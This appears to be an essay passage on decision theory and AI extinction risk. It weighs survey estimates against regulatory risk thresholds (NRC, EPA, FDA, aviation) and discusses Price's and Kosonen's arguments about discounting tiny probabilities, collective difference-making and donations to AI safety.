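Giving estimates of AI risk 1% weight doesn't require giving every alarming claim the same weight, because the weight should depend on the evidence. If a mugger says he is 5% likely to start a nuclear war, the pedestrian can give that less weight, since he knows that strangers in the street almost never control nuclear weapons and that this one wants his wallet. The estimates of AI risk come from hundreds of researchers who answered a survey and from forecasters who had no such motive. They may all be mistaken, but it is hard to see what evidence would make a sceptic as sure of that as the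 pedestrian is that the mugger's claim is false.

By this calculation, the philosophical dispute over discounting also matters little for the total risk. Even Buffon, whose threshold for ignoring probabilities is very high, would have counted a probability of 1 in 2,000. Monton would count it too, since his threshold is about a trillion times lower than that.

### Price's argument for a low bar

The philosopher Huw Price reaches a similar conclusion from ordinary safety engineering practice. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price 2023) responds to a *Nature* editorial that urged people to stop talking about an AI doomsday and deal with the harms AI already causes. Price thinks the editors overlooked a basic principle of risk management: the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it must be before we can safely ignore it.

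The principle gives the two sides of the debate unequal burdens of proof. An emergency room treats many people who turn out not to have had a heart attack, because missing one can be fatal. A criminal court accepts some wrongful acquittals to avoid wrongful convictions. Price argues that, similarly, people who want to set aside an extinction risk need much stronger evidence than people who want to investigate it. He objects that those who dismiss the danger haven't considered how likely they are to be wrong and how certain they would need to be. He doesn't claim that the warnings are correct, and he acknowledges that major figures in AI disagree about them.

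His example of getting this wrong is the Space Shuttle *Challenger*, which exploded in 1986 after cold weather damaged seals in its booster rockets. The day before, engineers had argued for hours that it was too dangerous to launch, but managers overruled them. The physicist Richard Feynman later reported that NASA's management put the risk of catastrophic failure at 1 in 100,000, while engineers he consulted said about 1 in 100.

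Price looks to commercial aviation for a standard for AI risk. With about 100,000 flights a day and perhaps three serious accidents a year, the rate is roughly 1 in 12 million flights, which he rounds to 1 in 10 million. He offers this as "a very crude upper bound" on the acceptable risk from AI that could threaten the species. A 1 in 10 million chance of extinction would mean 800 expected deaths.

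The comparison is crude because the aviation figure is a risk per flight, and it isn't clear what corresponds to a flight for AI. It could be one new model, one year of development or the whole transition to machines more capable than people. A person who takes 600 flights in her life has about a 1 in 20,000 chance of dying in a crash, assuming every serious accident kills everyone aboard. Similarly, if each new model carried a 1 in 10 million risk and companies released 1,000 of them, the total risk would be about 1 in 10,000.

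Price's own principle also implies that the bar should be much lower than aviation's, which is presumably why he calls his figure an upper bound. If an airliner carries 150 people, and the acceptable probability falls in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for eight billion is

10⁻⁷ × 150 / (8 × 10⁹) ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁵

This is close to Kent's limit, though Kent's is per year. Nobody could show that an advanced AI system meets it. But the survey estimates are so far above even 1 in 10 million that Price doesn't need the stricter figure to show the danger deserves attention.

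Price allows people to ignore sufficiently improbable disasters, but his cutoff falls as the stakes rise. He recognizes that this invites Pascal's mugging, since someone could block almost any activity by describing a large enough disaster. He calls this "a reasonable point" but replies that in practice we have to consider the expertise of the person who raises the concern. He adds that the problem doesn't arise for AI at present, because the probabilities that experts claim are far from tiny.

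His first answer explains why we may dismiss the mugger's story, but not what to do when a genuine expert reports a one-in-a-trillion chance of disaster. His second answer is the important one for AI. A critic can reply that it assumes the experts' numbers are right, which is what she disputes. But the case would resemble a mugging only if she rejected those numbers with the near-certainty shown in the table above.

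### Whether the estimates are too unreliable to compare

The most serious objection is that it makes no sense to compare a survey of opinions with a regulator's limit. An FDA scientist can calculate a cancer risk from doses and tumour counts in animals, but a researcher who puts extinction at 10% has no comparable data. Hinton told the BBC that a 10% chance within a decade was not an unreasonable estimate, but he also said, "Nobody knows how to estimate it". If he is right, multiplying 10% by eight billion people gives an expected death toll that has very little meaning, even though it looks exact.

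The surveys are open to criticism. Only 10% of the people whom AI Impacts contacted in 2024 responded, and those worried about AI may have been more willing to take part. Wording also affects the results. Researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when asked when all occupations could be automated, they gave a 50% chance by 2098. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a gap of more than 69 years in the previous survey, and adds that surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. People who give such different answers to such similar questions may not have a settled opinion about extinction.

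Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objects to how AI Impacts framed its question about extinction. Portfolio describes a separate study that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their main concern, and only 3% named existential risk. The two surveys' results are compatible, since a person can give extinction a 10% chance and still worry more about disinformation. But they suggest that many respondents had not thought much about extinction until someone asked for a percentage. Knowing how AI systems work also doesn't make researchers experts on how governments or armies would respond to a dangerous one.

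In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the survey's leader replies that people underestimate how robust its methods are because of misunderstandings. The wording of the extinction question does seem to matter less than the wording about automation. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that in 2023, between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the version of the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction. But all the versions asked for the probability of the same event, so they don't rule out that the question itself puts the idea in people's heads.

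Low response rates matter less to this comparison than one might expect. Suppose that everyone who was invited in 2024 but gave no usable answer thinks the risk is exactly zero. The 1,489 people who answered one of the three versions gave a mean of 18.2%, so the mean for all 19,874 invitations would be

0.182 × 1,489 / 19,874 ≈ 1.4%

This is still about 14,000 times the one-in-a-million cutoff. The median would drop to zero, and a critic may prefer it because a few extreme answers can't move it. But someone who trusts these researchers equally and doesn't know which of them is right has more reason to use the mean.

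Price answers the broader objection by arguing that risk managers rarely have probabilities based only on data. The *Challenger* engineers had no large trials of shuttle launches in freezing weather. They had some evidence about the seals and their own judgment, and somebody had to decide whether to launch. He thinks the AI case differs only in degree, and that when inaction is itself a choice, people have to use rough estimates if they have nothing better. But the difference is large. The *Challenger* engineers knew the seals and had seen how cold affected them, whereas nobody has studied an AI system capable of killing everyone.

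A stronger reply is that uncertainty usually makes regulators more cautious. FDA exempted untested packaging chemicals only at doses so low that the added risk would probably be tiny even if the chemicals caused cancer. EPA assessed waste sites using upper estimates of exposure. Neither agency took a lack of good measurements to mean that there was no danger. An agency that took the same approach to AI would use the highest risk estimate consistent with the evidence, and poor evidence would raise that estimate.

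The objection also requires the estimates to be far too high. The middle half of the 2024 answers runs from 1% to 25%, and even 1% is 10,000 times the one-in-a-million cutoff. Almost all the respondents could share the same mistake. Perhaps intelligence gives a system much less power than they imagine, or people would always have time to intervene. Some members of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected smaller disasters to bring in protective rules before AI could kill 10% of humanity. These are good reasons to favour the lower estimates, but they fall well short of showing that extinction is less likely than one in a million.

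The objection does succeed against more precise uses of the numbers. Nobody could use them to show that one company's plan carries a risk of 1 in 5 million and another's 1 in 20 million, which makes a limit like Price's hard to enforce.

### Numerical limits for AI

In 2024, Koessler and colleagues found that AI companies did not appear to have clear versions of what they call risk thresholds, which are limits on the acceptable probability of a harm of a given severity. The companies instead used capability thresholds, such as a model's ability to help someone make a biological weapon, and required stronger safeguards once a model reached them. OpenAI called its limits "risk thresholds", but it defined them by what models can do. When setting these limits, companies seemed to consider whether a capability *could* lead to large-scale harm more than how likely it was to do so.

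Governments had no such number either. The European Union's AI Act requires safety measures for the most powerful general-purpose models to be proportionate to the severity and probability of the risks, but doesn't specify what probability is too high. It identifies those models mainly by how much computation went into training them. At a summit in South Korea in 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable, which they could define by capabilities instead of probabilities. Policies have kept changing, so a review from 2024 can't show whether any company or government had adopted a numerical limit for extinction risk by late 2026. Governments can also restrict AI without such a limit. In June 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, the American government used an export-control directive to suspend foreign nationals' access to two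 Anthropic models.

Koessler and colleagues see good reasons for setting numerical risk limits. A company that decides in advance what risk it will accept can't later persuade itself that whatever risk it finds is acceptable. A common measure, such as expected deaths, would also let it compare cyberattacks with biological weapons and spend its safety budget where it does the most good. But a strict limit gives a company an incentive to produce a low estimate, and someone has to decide how much risk the benefits of AI justify. They think regulators have more right than companies to make that decision.

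Koessler and colleagues propose using probabilities of harm to set capability thresholds. A company first states the highest probability of some harm that it will accept. It then traces the steps by which a model could cause that harm and estimates the capability level at which the probability would exceed that limit without further safeguards. At that level, the company must add safeguards or stop. Because the estimates are so unreliable, Koessler and colleagues want them to inform such decisions but not be the only basis for them, and to carry more weight if the methods improve.

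## Small additions to AI extinction risk and small reductions in it

Someone who accepts that AI might well destroy humanity can still doubt that her own choices make any difference. A single model release, donation, career or rule may change the probability of extinction by less than one in a million, even if the total risk is several percent. Regulators' practice gives more support to ignoring these small changes than to ignoring the total risk, because agencies regularly allow small additions to risk.

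### Additions below one in a million

The NRC has a written rule of this kind for reactor operators who want to change the terms of a licence. Under NRC's *RG 1.174, Rev. 3*, the commission can review a change that adds less than one in a million to the annual chance of core damage without a calculation of the reactor's total risk. If the change adds between one in a million and 1 in 100,000, the operator has to show that the reactor's total annual chance of core damage is below 1 in 10,000. The commission would not normally consider a larger increase. For a large early release of radioactive material, which is worse for the public than damage that stays inside the plant, each of these figures is ten times lower.

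NRC doesn't treat the small additions as zero. A hundred changes, each adding just under one in a million, would use up nearly all of the 1 in 10,000. The draft that NRC (1997) described therefore required increases in risk "and their cumulative effect" to be small, and the later guide has a section on tracking cumulative changes. If there are signs that a reactor's total risk is considerably above 1 in 10,000, the guide calls for ways to lower it, even if the proposed change would add very little.

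An AI company could not easily claim this exemption. A 3% chance of extinction over the rest of the century is about 1 in 2,500 a year, four times the ceiling for the reactor, and damage to a reactor core may not kill anyone. A small calculated addition to risk is also not enough to qualify. NRC asks whether a change weakens the plant's design, its means of preventing core damage, its containment or its emergency planning, because the calculations leave out failures nobody has foreseen. Many of the failures people fear from AI are of that kind, so a developer's estimate of one in a million deserves less trust than a reactor operator's.

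A thousand AI releases, each with a one-in-a-million risk of causing extinction, carry a combined risk of about 1 in 1,000, or eight million expected deaths. If 20 companies made 50 such releases each, every company could truthfully report a total risk of 1 in 20,000. A reactor has one operator and one licensing agency, which can keep a running total. An AI company knows too little about its rivals' models to do the same for the industry, and a national regulator would miss releases from abroad. To apply the reactor rule to AI, governments would need a body that sees all the releases and can refuse one even if it looks harmless on its own.

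That body couldn't simply add the numbers up. The sum could be too high if the releases are all dangerous only on one doubtful theory about AI, because then, as with the threats from eight billion muggers, a thousand releases may carry little more risk than one. The sum could also be too low. If two companies are each about to release a model that would raise the risk by 1 in 1,000, and one release does all the damage that two would, each can truthfully say that its own release adds nothing because the other's is coming anyway. Adding those figures gives zero, but together the companies add 1 in 1,000. Probability discounting doesn't cause this problem but worsens it by giving each company a second excuse.

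A threshold also removes the incentive to make a release safer once its risk is below the threshold. Barrington (2022) points out in *Deontological decision theory* that agents who ignore improbable states become indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one. With a threshold of one in a million, a developer would have no preference between a model with a 1 in 2 million chance of causing extinction and a modified version with a 1 in 2 billion chance, though the expected deaths are 4,000 for the first and 4 for the second. A tiebreaker would favour the safer version, but only if it cost nothing extra.

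### How agencies treat small reductions

A measure that cuts the chance of extinction by one in a million saves 8,000 present lives in expectation. Whether regulators' cutoffs would exclude it depends on how large the risk is to begin with. When EPA leaves a waste site alone because it adds less than one in a million to the most exposed person's cancer risk, the agency also forgoes a reduction of that size. Adler notes that a cutoff can be defined by how much mitigation would change the probability of harm. But EPA's rule exempts sites whose total contribution to risk is small. If a site added 1 in 1,000, the rule would not require the agency to disregard a measure because it lowered that risk by only one in a million.

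Estimates of AI risk are far above any such cutoff, so a small reduction in that risk is like partly cleaning up a dangerous site. The NRC similarly accepts, on the measure of core damage, any change that clearly lowers its frequency, however small the improvement, and generally doesn't require a detailed calculation.

It is easier to permit a risk reduction than to pay for one. In the carcinogen decisions that Travis and colleagues reviewed, regulation at middling levels of risk depended on the cost per life saved. Suppose a rule would cut the lifetime cancer risk of 230 million people by 1 in 10 million each. It would prevent an expected 23 deaths, and at $2 million per life, roughly the dividing line in those decisions, it would be worth up to $46 million. Someone who rounded each person's reduction down to zero would conclude that the rule prevents no deaths. The calculation includes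 no minimum reduction per person, although officials could impose one.

However, someone who discounts tiny probabilities can count the 23 lives the cancer rule is expected to save and still reject the 8,000 expected from the measure against extinction. If people's risks are independent, the chance that the cancer rule saves nobody is about 1 in 10 billion. The extinction measure has a one-in-a-million chance of saving everyone and otherwise saves nobody. An official who pays for the cancer rule can predict that it will save lives, so her willingness to count small reductions in each person's risk doesn't commit her to counting a small reduction in the risk of a shared catastrophe, nor does it set a precedent for ignoring one.

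Everyone dying together might even be a reason to give the risk more weight. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) quotes the economist Robson's claim that a gamble that each person faces separately is strictly preferable to a shared gamble with the same odds. Robson was writing about correlated risks short of extinction. If his claim extends to extinction, removing a one-in-a-million risk shared by everyone is worth more than removing eight billion separate one-in-a-million risks. But this argument concerns how bad the shared outcome is, so it won't persuade someone who gives its probability no weight.

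The main argument of *The Paradox of Doom* offers another explanation of why people might do little about extinction. People who acknowledge the danger expect shorter lives, which makes them more impatient and so less willing to pay now for safety later. An annual risk of 1 in 2,500 would have only a slight effect, reducing the value of a benefit 50 years away by about 2%. The effect would be much larger for someone who expected a 10% chance of extinction in the next decade. In both cases, the person discounts the future because she may not live to see it, and she may still be giving every probability its full weight.

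### What a donation might achieve

Longtermism is the view that our acts matter most for their effects on the far future. Kosonen asks whether probability discounting undermines it, both in the last chapter of her thesis and in a working paper, *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* (2023). Her example is Shivani, a donor borrowed from Greaves and MacAskill. Shivani has $10,000 and would save about 2.5 lives by spending it on bed nets against malaria.

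To estimate what the money would do for AI safety, Kosonen starts from a 0.1% chance that AI causes a catastrophe at least as bad as extinction this century. She assumes that $1 billion of safety work would remove 1% of that risk, and gives Shivani credit for her share of the spending:

0.001 × 0.01 × 10,000 / 10⁹ = 10⁻¹⁰

Similar estimates for pandemics and asteroids are much smaller. The column for people alive today adds a rough calculation that assumes the catastrophe would kill all eight billion.

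| Use of $10,000 | Cut in the risk this century | People alive today saved, in expectation | Expected future lives needed to match the bed nets |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 1 in 10 billion | 0.8 | 25 billion |
| Pandemic prevention | 1 in 50 trillion | 0.00016 | 125 trillion |
| Asteroid detection | 1 in 33,000 trillion | Less than a millionth | 83,000 trillion |

All three reductions are far below one in a million, but Monton's threshold of 1 in 2 quadrillion would exclude only the asteroid work. A reduction of 1 in 10 billion is 200,000 times his threshold, so Monton, the best-known defender of discounting, would have to count Shivani's donation to AI safety.

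The 0.1% risk estimate is deliberately cautious. At 3%, the donation would save 24 people alive today and beat the bed nets without counting future people. The weakest number is the 1% reduction for $1 billion, which Kosonen takes from Greaves and MacAskill as plausible. No one has observed safety spending avert an AI catastrophe, so the true effect could easily be ten times larger or smaller, or the money could fund work that speeds up dangerous systems.

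### Ignoring outcomes or ignoring one's own influence

Suppose first that Shivani ignores improbable *outcomes*. Even a 1 in 1,000 risk of extinction is above most thresholds, so she would not ignore it unless she divided extinction into much less probable outcomes, for example by the hour in which it happens. Kosonen replies that no acceptable way of dividing outcomes could require people to ignore a total risk of 1 in 10.

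Tail discounting avoids the problem of division. Extinction in the near future probably isn't at either end of the range of outcomes, because humanity might survive into a very good future or into one with so much suffering that extinction would have been better. If both of these possibilities have a probability above the threshold, tail discounting counts extinction in full, even if it is extremely unlikely, and also counts a reduction of 1 in 10 billion in its risk.

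The rule does cut off the best futures, perhaps including those in which people settle other planets or create digital minds. Longtermists often rely on such futures for their large populations, but Kosonen finds that Shivani doesn't need them, because enough future people remain. With a steady population of 11 billion and lives of 80 years, 25 billion people would live in 182 years. Humanity can expect to last at least that long beyond the next century if the risk of extinction is constant and no higher than 0.38% a year. The philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe this century, which includes disasters other than extinction, works out at about 0.18% a year.

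On the pessimistic assumption that a risk of 0.18% a year continues indefinitely, Shivani's donation would save only about six future lives in expectation, compared with 2.5 from the bed nets. Kosonen reports the philosopher David Thorstad's point that high continuing risk makes the future shorter and so less valuable to protect. Longtermists who think the danger is great usually expect it to fall sharply if humanity survives the next century or two, but Thorstad doubts this.

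Now suppose that Shivani ignores improbable *states*, and divides the possibilities by whether her donation matters.

| | AI catastrophe whatever she does | Her donation decides | No AI catastrophe whatever she does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | About 0.1% | 1 in 10 billion | About 99.9% |
| She donates | Catastrophe | No catastrophe | No catastrophe |
| She does nothing | Catastrophe | Catastrophe | No catastrophe |

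If her threshold is above 1 in 10 billion, she drops the middle column. Donating to AI safety then has no value in her calculation, so she should buy bed nets. This is the discounter's best case for ignoring small reductions in risk, and it holds however likely the catastrophe is, because it depends only on the size of her influence.

Its weakness is the choice of which states to group into one column. Kosonen asks why Shivani should group together all the ways she might prevent a catastrophe. These scenarios differ in value, and if she separated them by value, each could be improbable enough to ignore even if her total chance of making a difference were high. Dividing states by the value of their outcomes can also lead her to choose an option that is never better than the alternative and sometimes worse, as happened with the two lotteries.

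Tarsney questions whether the middle column deserves so much attention, because he thinks we should care about how things turn out rather than about the difference we make. On that view, the donation slightly lowers a risk that isn't tiny, and tail discounting counts the change in full, as it did for the woman who believed in heaven. Yet he thinks anyone who finds it fanatical to chase a tiny chance of a prize will also find it fanatical to chase a tiny improvement in a large chance.

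The table would be wrong if history is very sensitive to small changes. Tarsney mentions in a footnote that every choice may have a substantial chance of causing a catastrophe and an almost equal chance of preventing one. A donation changes who gets hired, who meets whom and when papers appear, and decades later different people may be running different laboratories. If so, Shivani's chance of making a difference is large, and only the *net* benefit is 1 in 10 billion. A rule that ignores improbable states would then not apply, because the states in which she makes a difference would not be improbable. This is speculative, but it is at least as realistic as assuming that her $10,000 changes nothing except in one case in 10 billion.

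### The asteroid that nobody stops

Kosonen has a more general objection to ignoring one's own influence. An asteroid will almost certainly hit the Earth unless someone stops it. There are many defence systems, each with a tiny chance of success and a small cost to use. Suppose ten million operators each have an independent 1 in 2 million chance of hitting the asteroid, and all of them ignore chances below one in a million. Each operator then counts only the cost of trying, so nobody fires and the asteroid almost certainly hits. If everyone had tried, they would have had a 99.3% chance of stopping it, by the formula for repeated risks.

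People who ignore improbable outcomes instead of improbable states would fire in this case, because the collision itself is likely. For them, Kosonen gives a second version in which many asteroids are approaching, each with a tiny chance of hitting, and each operator can target only one. If there are ten million asteroids and each has a 1 in 2 million chance of hitting, every operator treats the danger from their own asteroid as negligible and does nothing, and at least one asteroid almost certainly hits.

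She calls these Each-We Dilemmas, in which each person does better by a theory's standards but the group does worse by those same standards. An expected utility theorist can avoid the dilemma by pointing to the size of the benefit, as Parfit did for voting. The discounter cannot, because they have already ignored the small probability that the benefit depends on.

The discounter can avoid these dilemmas through what Kosonen calls collective difference-making, on which each person should consider whether everyone's choices together have a non-negligible chance of making a difference. Everyone could adopt a threshold so low that the dilemmas disappear. Or each person could reason as though she faced everyone's choices herself, one after another. This second approach extends to groups Monton's view of one person who runs the same risk many times.

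If 100,000 donors each gave $10,000 to AI safety, they would spend $1 billion and, on the cautious figures above, reduce the risk by 1 in 100,000. That would save 80,000 present lives in expectation, and Kosonen thinks the probability is large enough to count. It is ten times a threshold of one in a million, but Buffon, whose threshold was 1 in 10,000, would still ignore it unless ten times as many donors were counted together. On the 3% estimate of the total risk, the original 100,000 donors would be enough to meet his threshold too.

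Kosonen concludes that discounting cannot undermine longtermism. If collective difference-making is plausible, Shivani should count her donation as part of the larger effort. If it isn't, discounting leads to disasters like the one in the asteroid case, and so is implausible. The second half of this argument is weaker than the first. A discounter could reply that many reasonable rules for individuals go badly when everybody follows them, and that the remedy is a law or an agreement to fire the defence systems, not a different theory of rational choice. But an agreement only helps if people keep it, and an operator who ignores the tiny chance that her own shot will matter has no reason of her own to keep it when nobody is watching.

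### What it costs to judge effects together

It is not obvious why one person should act on a probability that belongs to a group. Kosonen surveys several answers. Some philosophers think groups have reasons to act, as individuals do, and that these give members reasons to do their part. Others think a person can help cause an outcome without making a difference to it, as a voter may help elect a candidate who wins by thousands of votes. Rule-consequentialists would say the operators should fire because a rule of firing has the best results.

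Evidential decision theory, by contrast, recommends the act that would be the best news about how things will go, whether or not the act causes the good result. If the operators think alike, one operator's decision to fire is evidence that the others are firing too, so the chance that the asteroid is stopped, given that she fires, may be high. The strength of this evidence depends on how similar the decision-makers are. Shivani's decision may be some evidence of what other donors with her education and sympathies will do, but it is very little evidence of how large a government's research budget will be.

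Each of these views also needs a rule for who belongs to the group. Suppose each planet in the galaxy has an asteroid heading for it and a single defence system with a tiny chance of success. If the operators consider only their own planets, nobody fires and every planet is lost, though some would probably have survived if all had tried. If they consider the whole galaxy, whether someone on Earth should fire depends on how many aliens have defence systems. Kosonen regards this as a real drawback, because what happens in places we cannot affect seems irrelevant to what we should do here. The more agents a person includes, the more often this problem arises, and if she includes enough of them she may never discount a tiny probability.

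She would also need to know how many other people face tiny chances, which seems impossible to estimate. An agent might give a tiny probability to there being countless others in her position. If she ignores that possibility, the group is small enough to justify ignoring it, but if she takes it seriously, the group becomes large enough to justify that instead. The theory gives her no way to decide whether to start by ignoring it.

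These puzzles matter less for AI than they might. Shivani can know that other people fund safety research without thinking about aliens, and a company can know that it will release more than one model without a theory of collective reasons. It is still unclear how similar efforts have to be before someone considering one of them should include the others. For example, a grant for technical research, a campaign for a new law and a decision to leave a laboratory are different kinds of effort that may all slightly reduce the same risk.

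### A person who acts alone

Suppose only one operator has a defence system, her chance of stopping the asteroid is 1 in 2 million, and nobody else anywhere faces a similar choice. Kosonen notes that, under collective difference-making, she should then not try if trying has any downside. Yet the expected number of deaths is 4,000 higher if she doesn't try.

The discounter can, without contradiction, tell ten million operators to fire and the solitary one not to bother, because the ten million together will almost certainly succeed and she will almost certainly fail. Like the pedestrian who meets the mugger, she won't face the choice often enough for expected deaths to become a good forecast of actual deaths.

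His reply is most convincing when the cost is high. Few people would blame her for refusing to give up her life for a 1 in 2 million chance of success. But if she only has to press a button and miss lunch, refusing seems outrageous. Parfit's example of the nuclear engineer draws on the same intuition. Discounting the probability to zero would justify refusing in both cases, since any cost outweighs a benefit that counts for nothing. If the size of the cost matters, the small probability must have some weight, though perhaps less than its expected deaths would give it.

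Few people who work on AI risk are in the solitary operator's position. The nearest example might be a mathematician with an idea for making advanced systems safe that nobody else believes in and that has a one-in-a-million chance of preventing extinction. She may reasonably decline to devote her career to it. But a foundation that could fund a thousand such ideas would have about a 1 in 1,000 chance that at least one worked, if their chances of success were independent. It could not justify rejecting them all on the grounds that each was unlikely to work.
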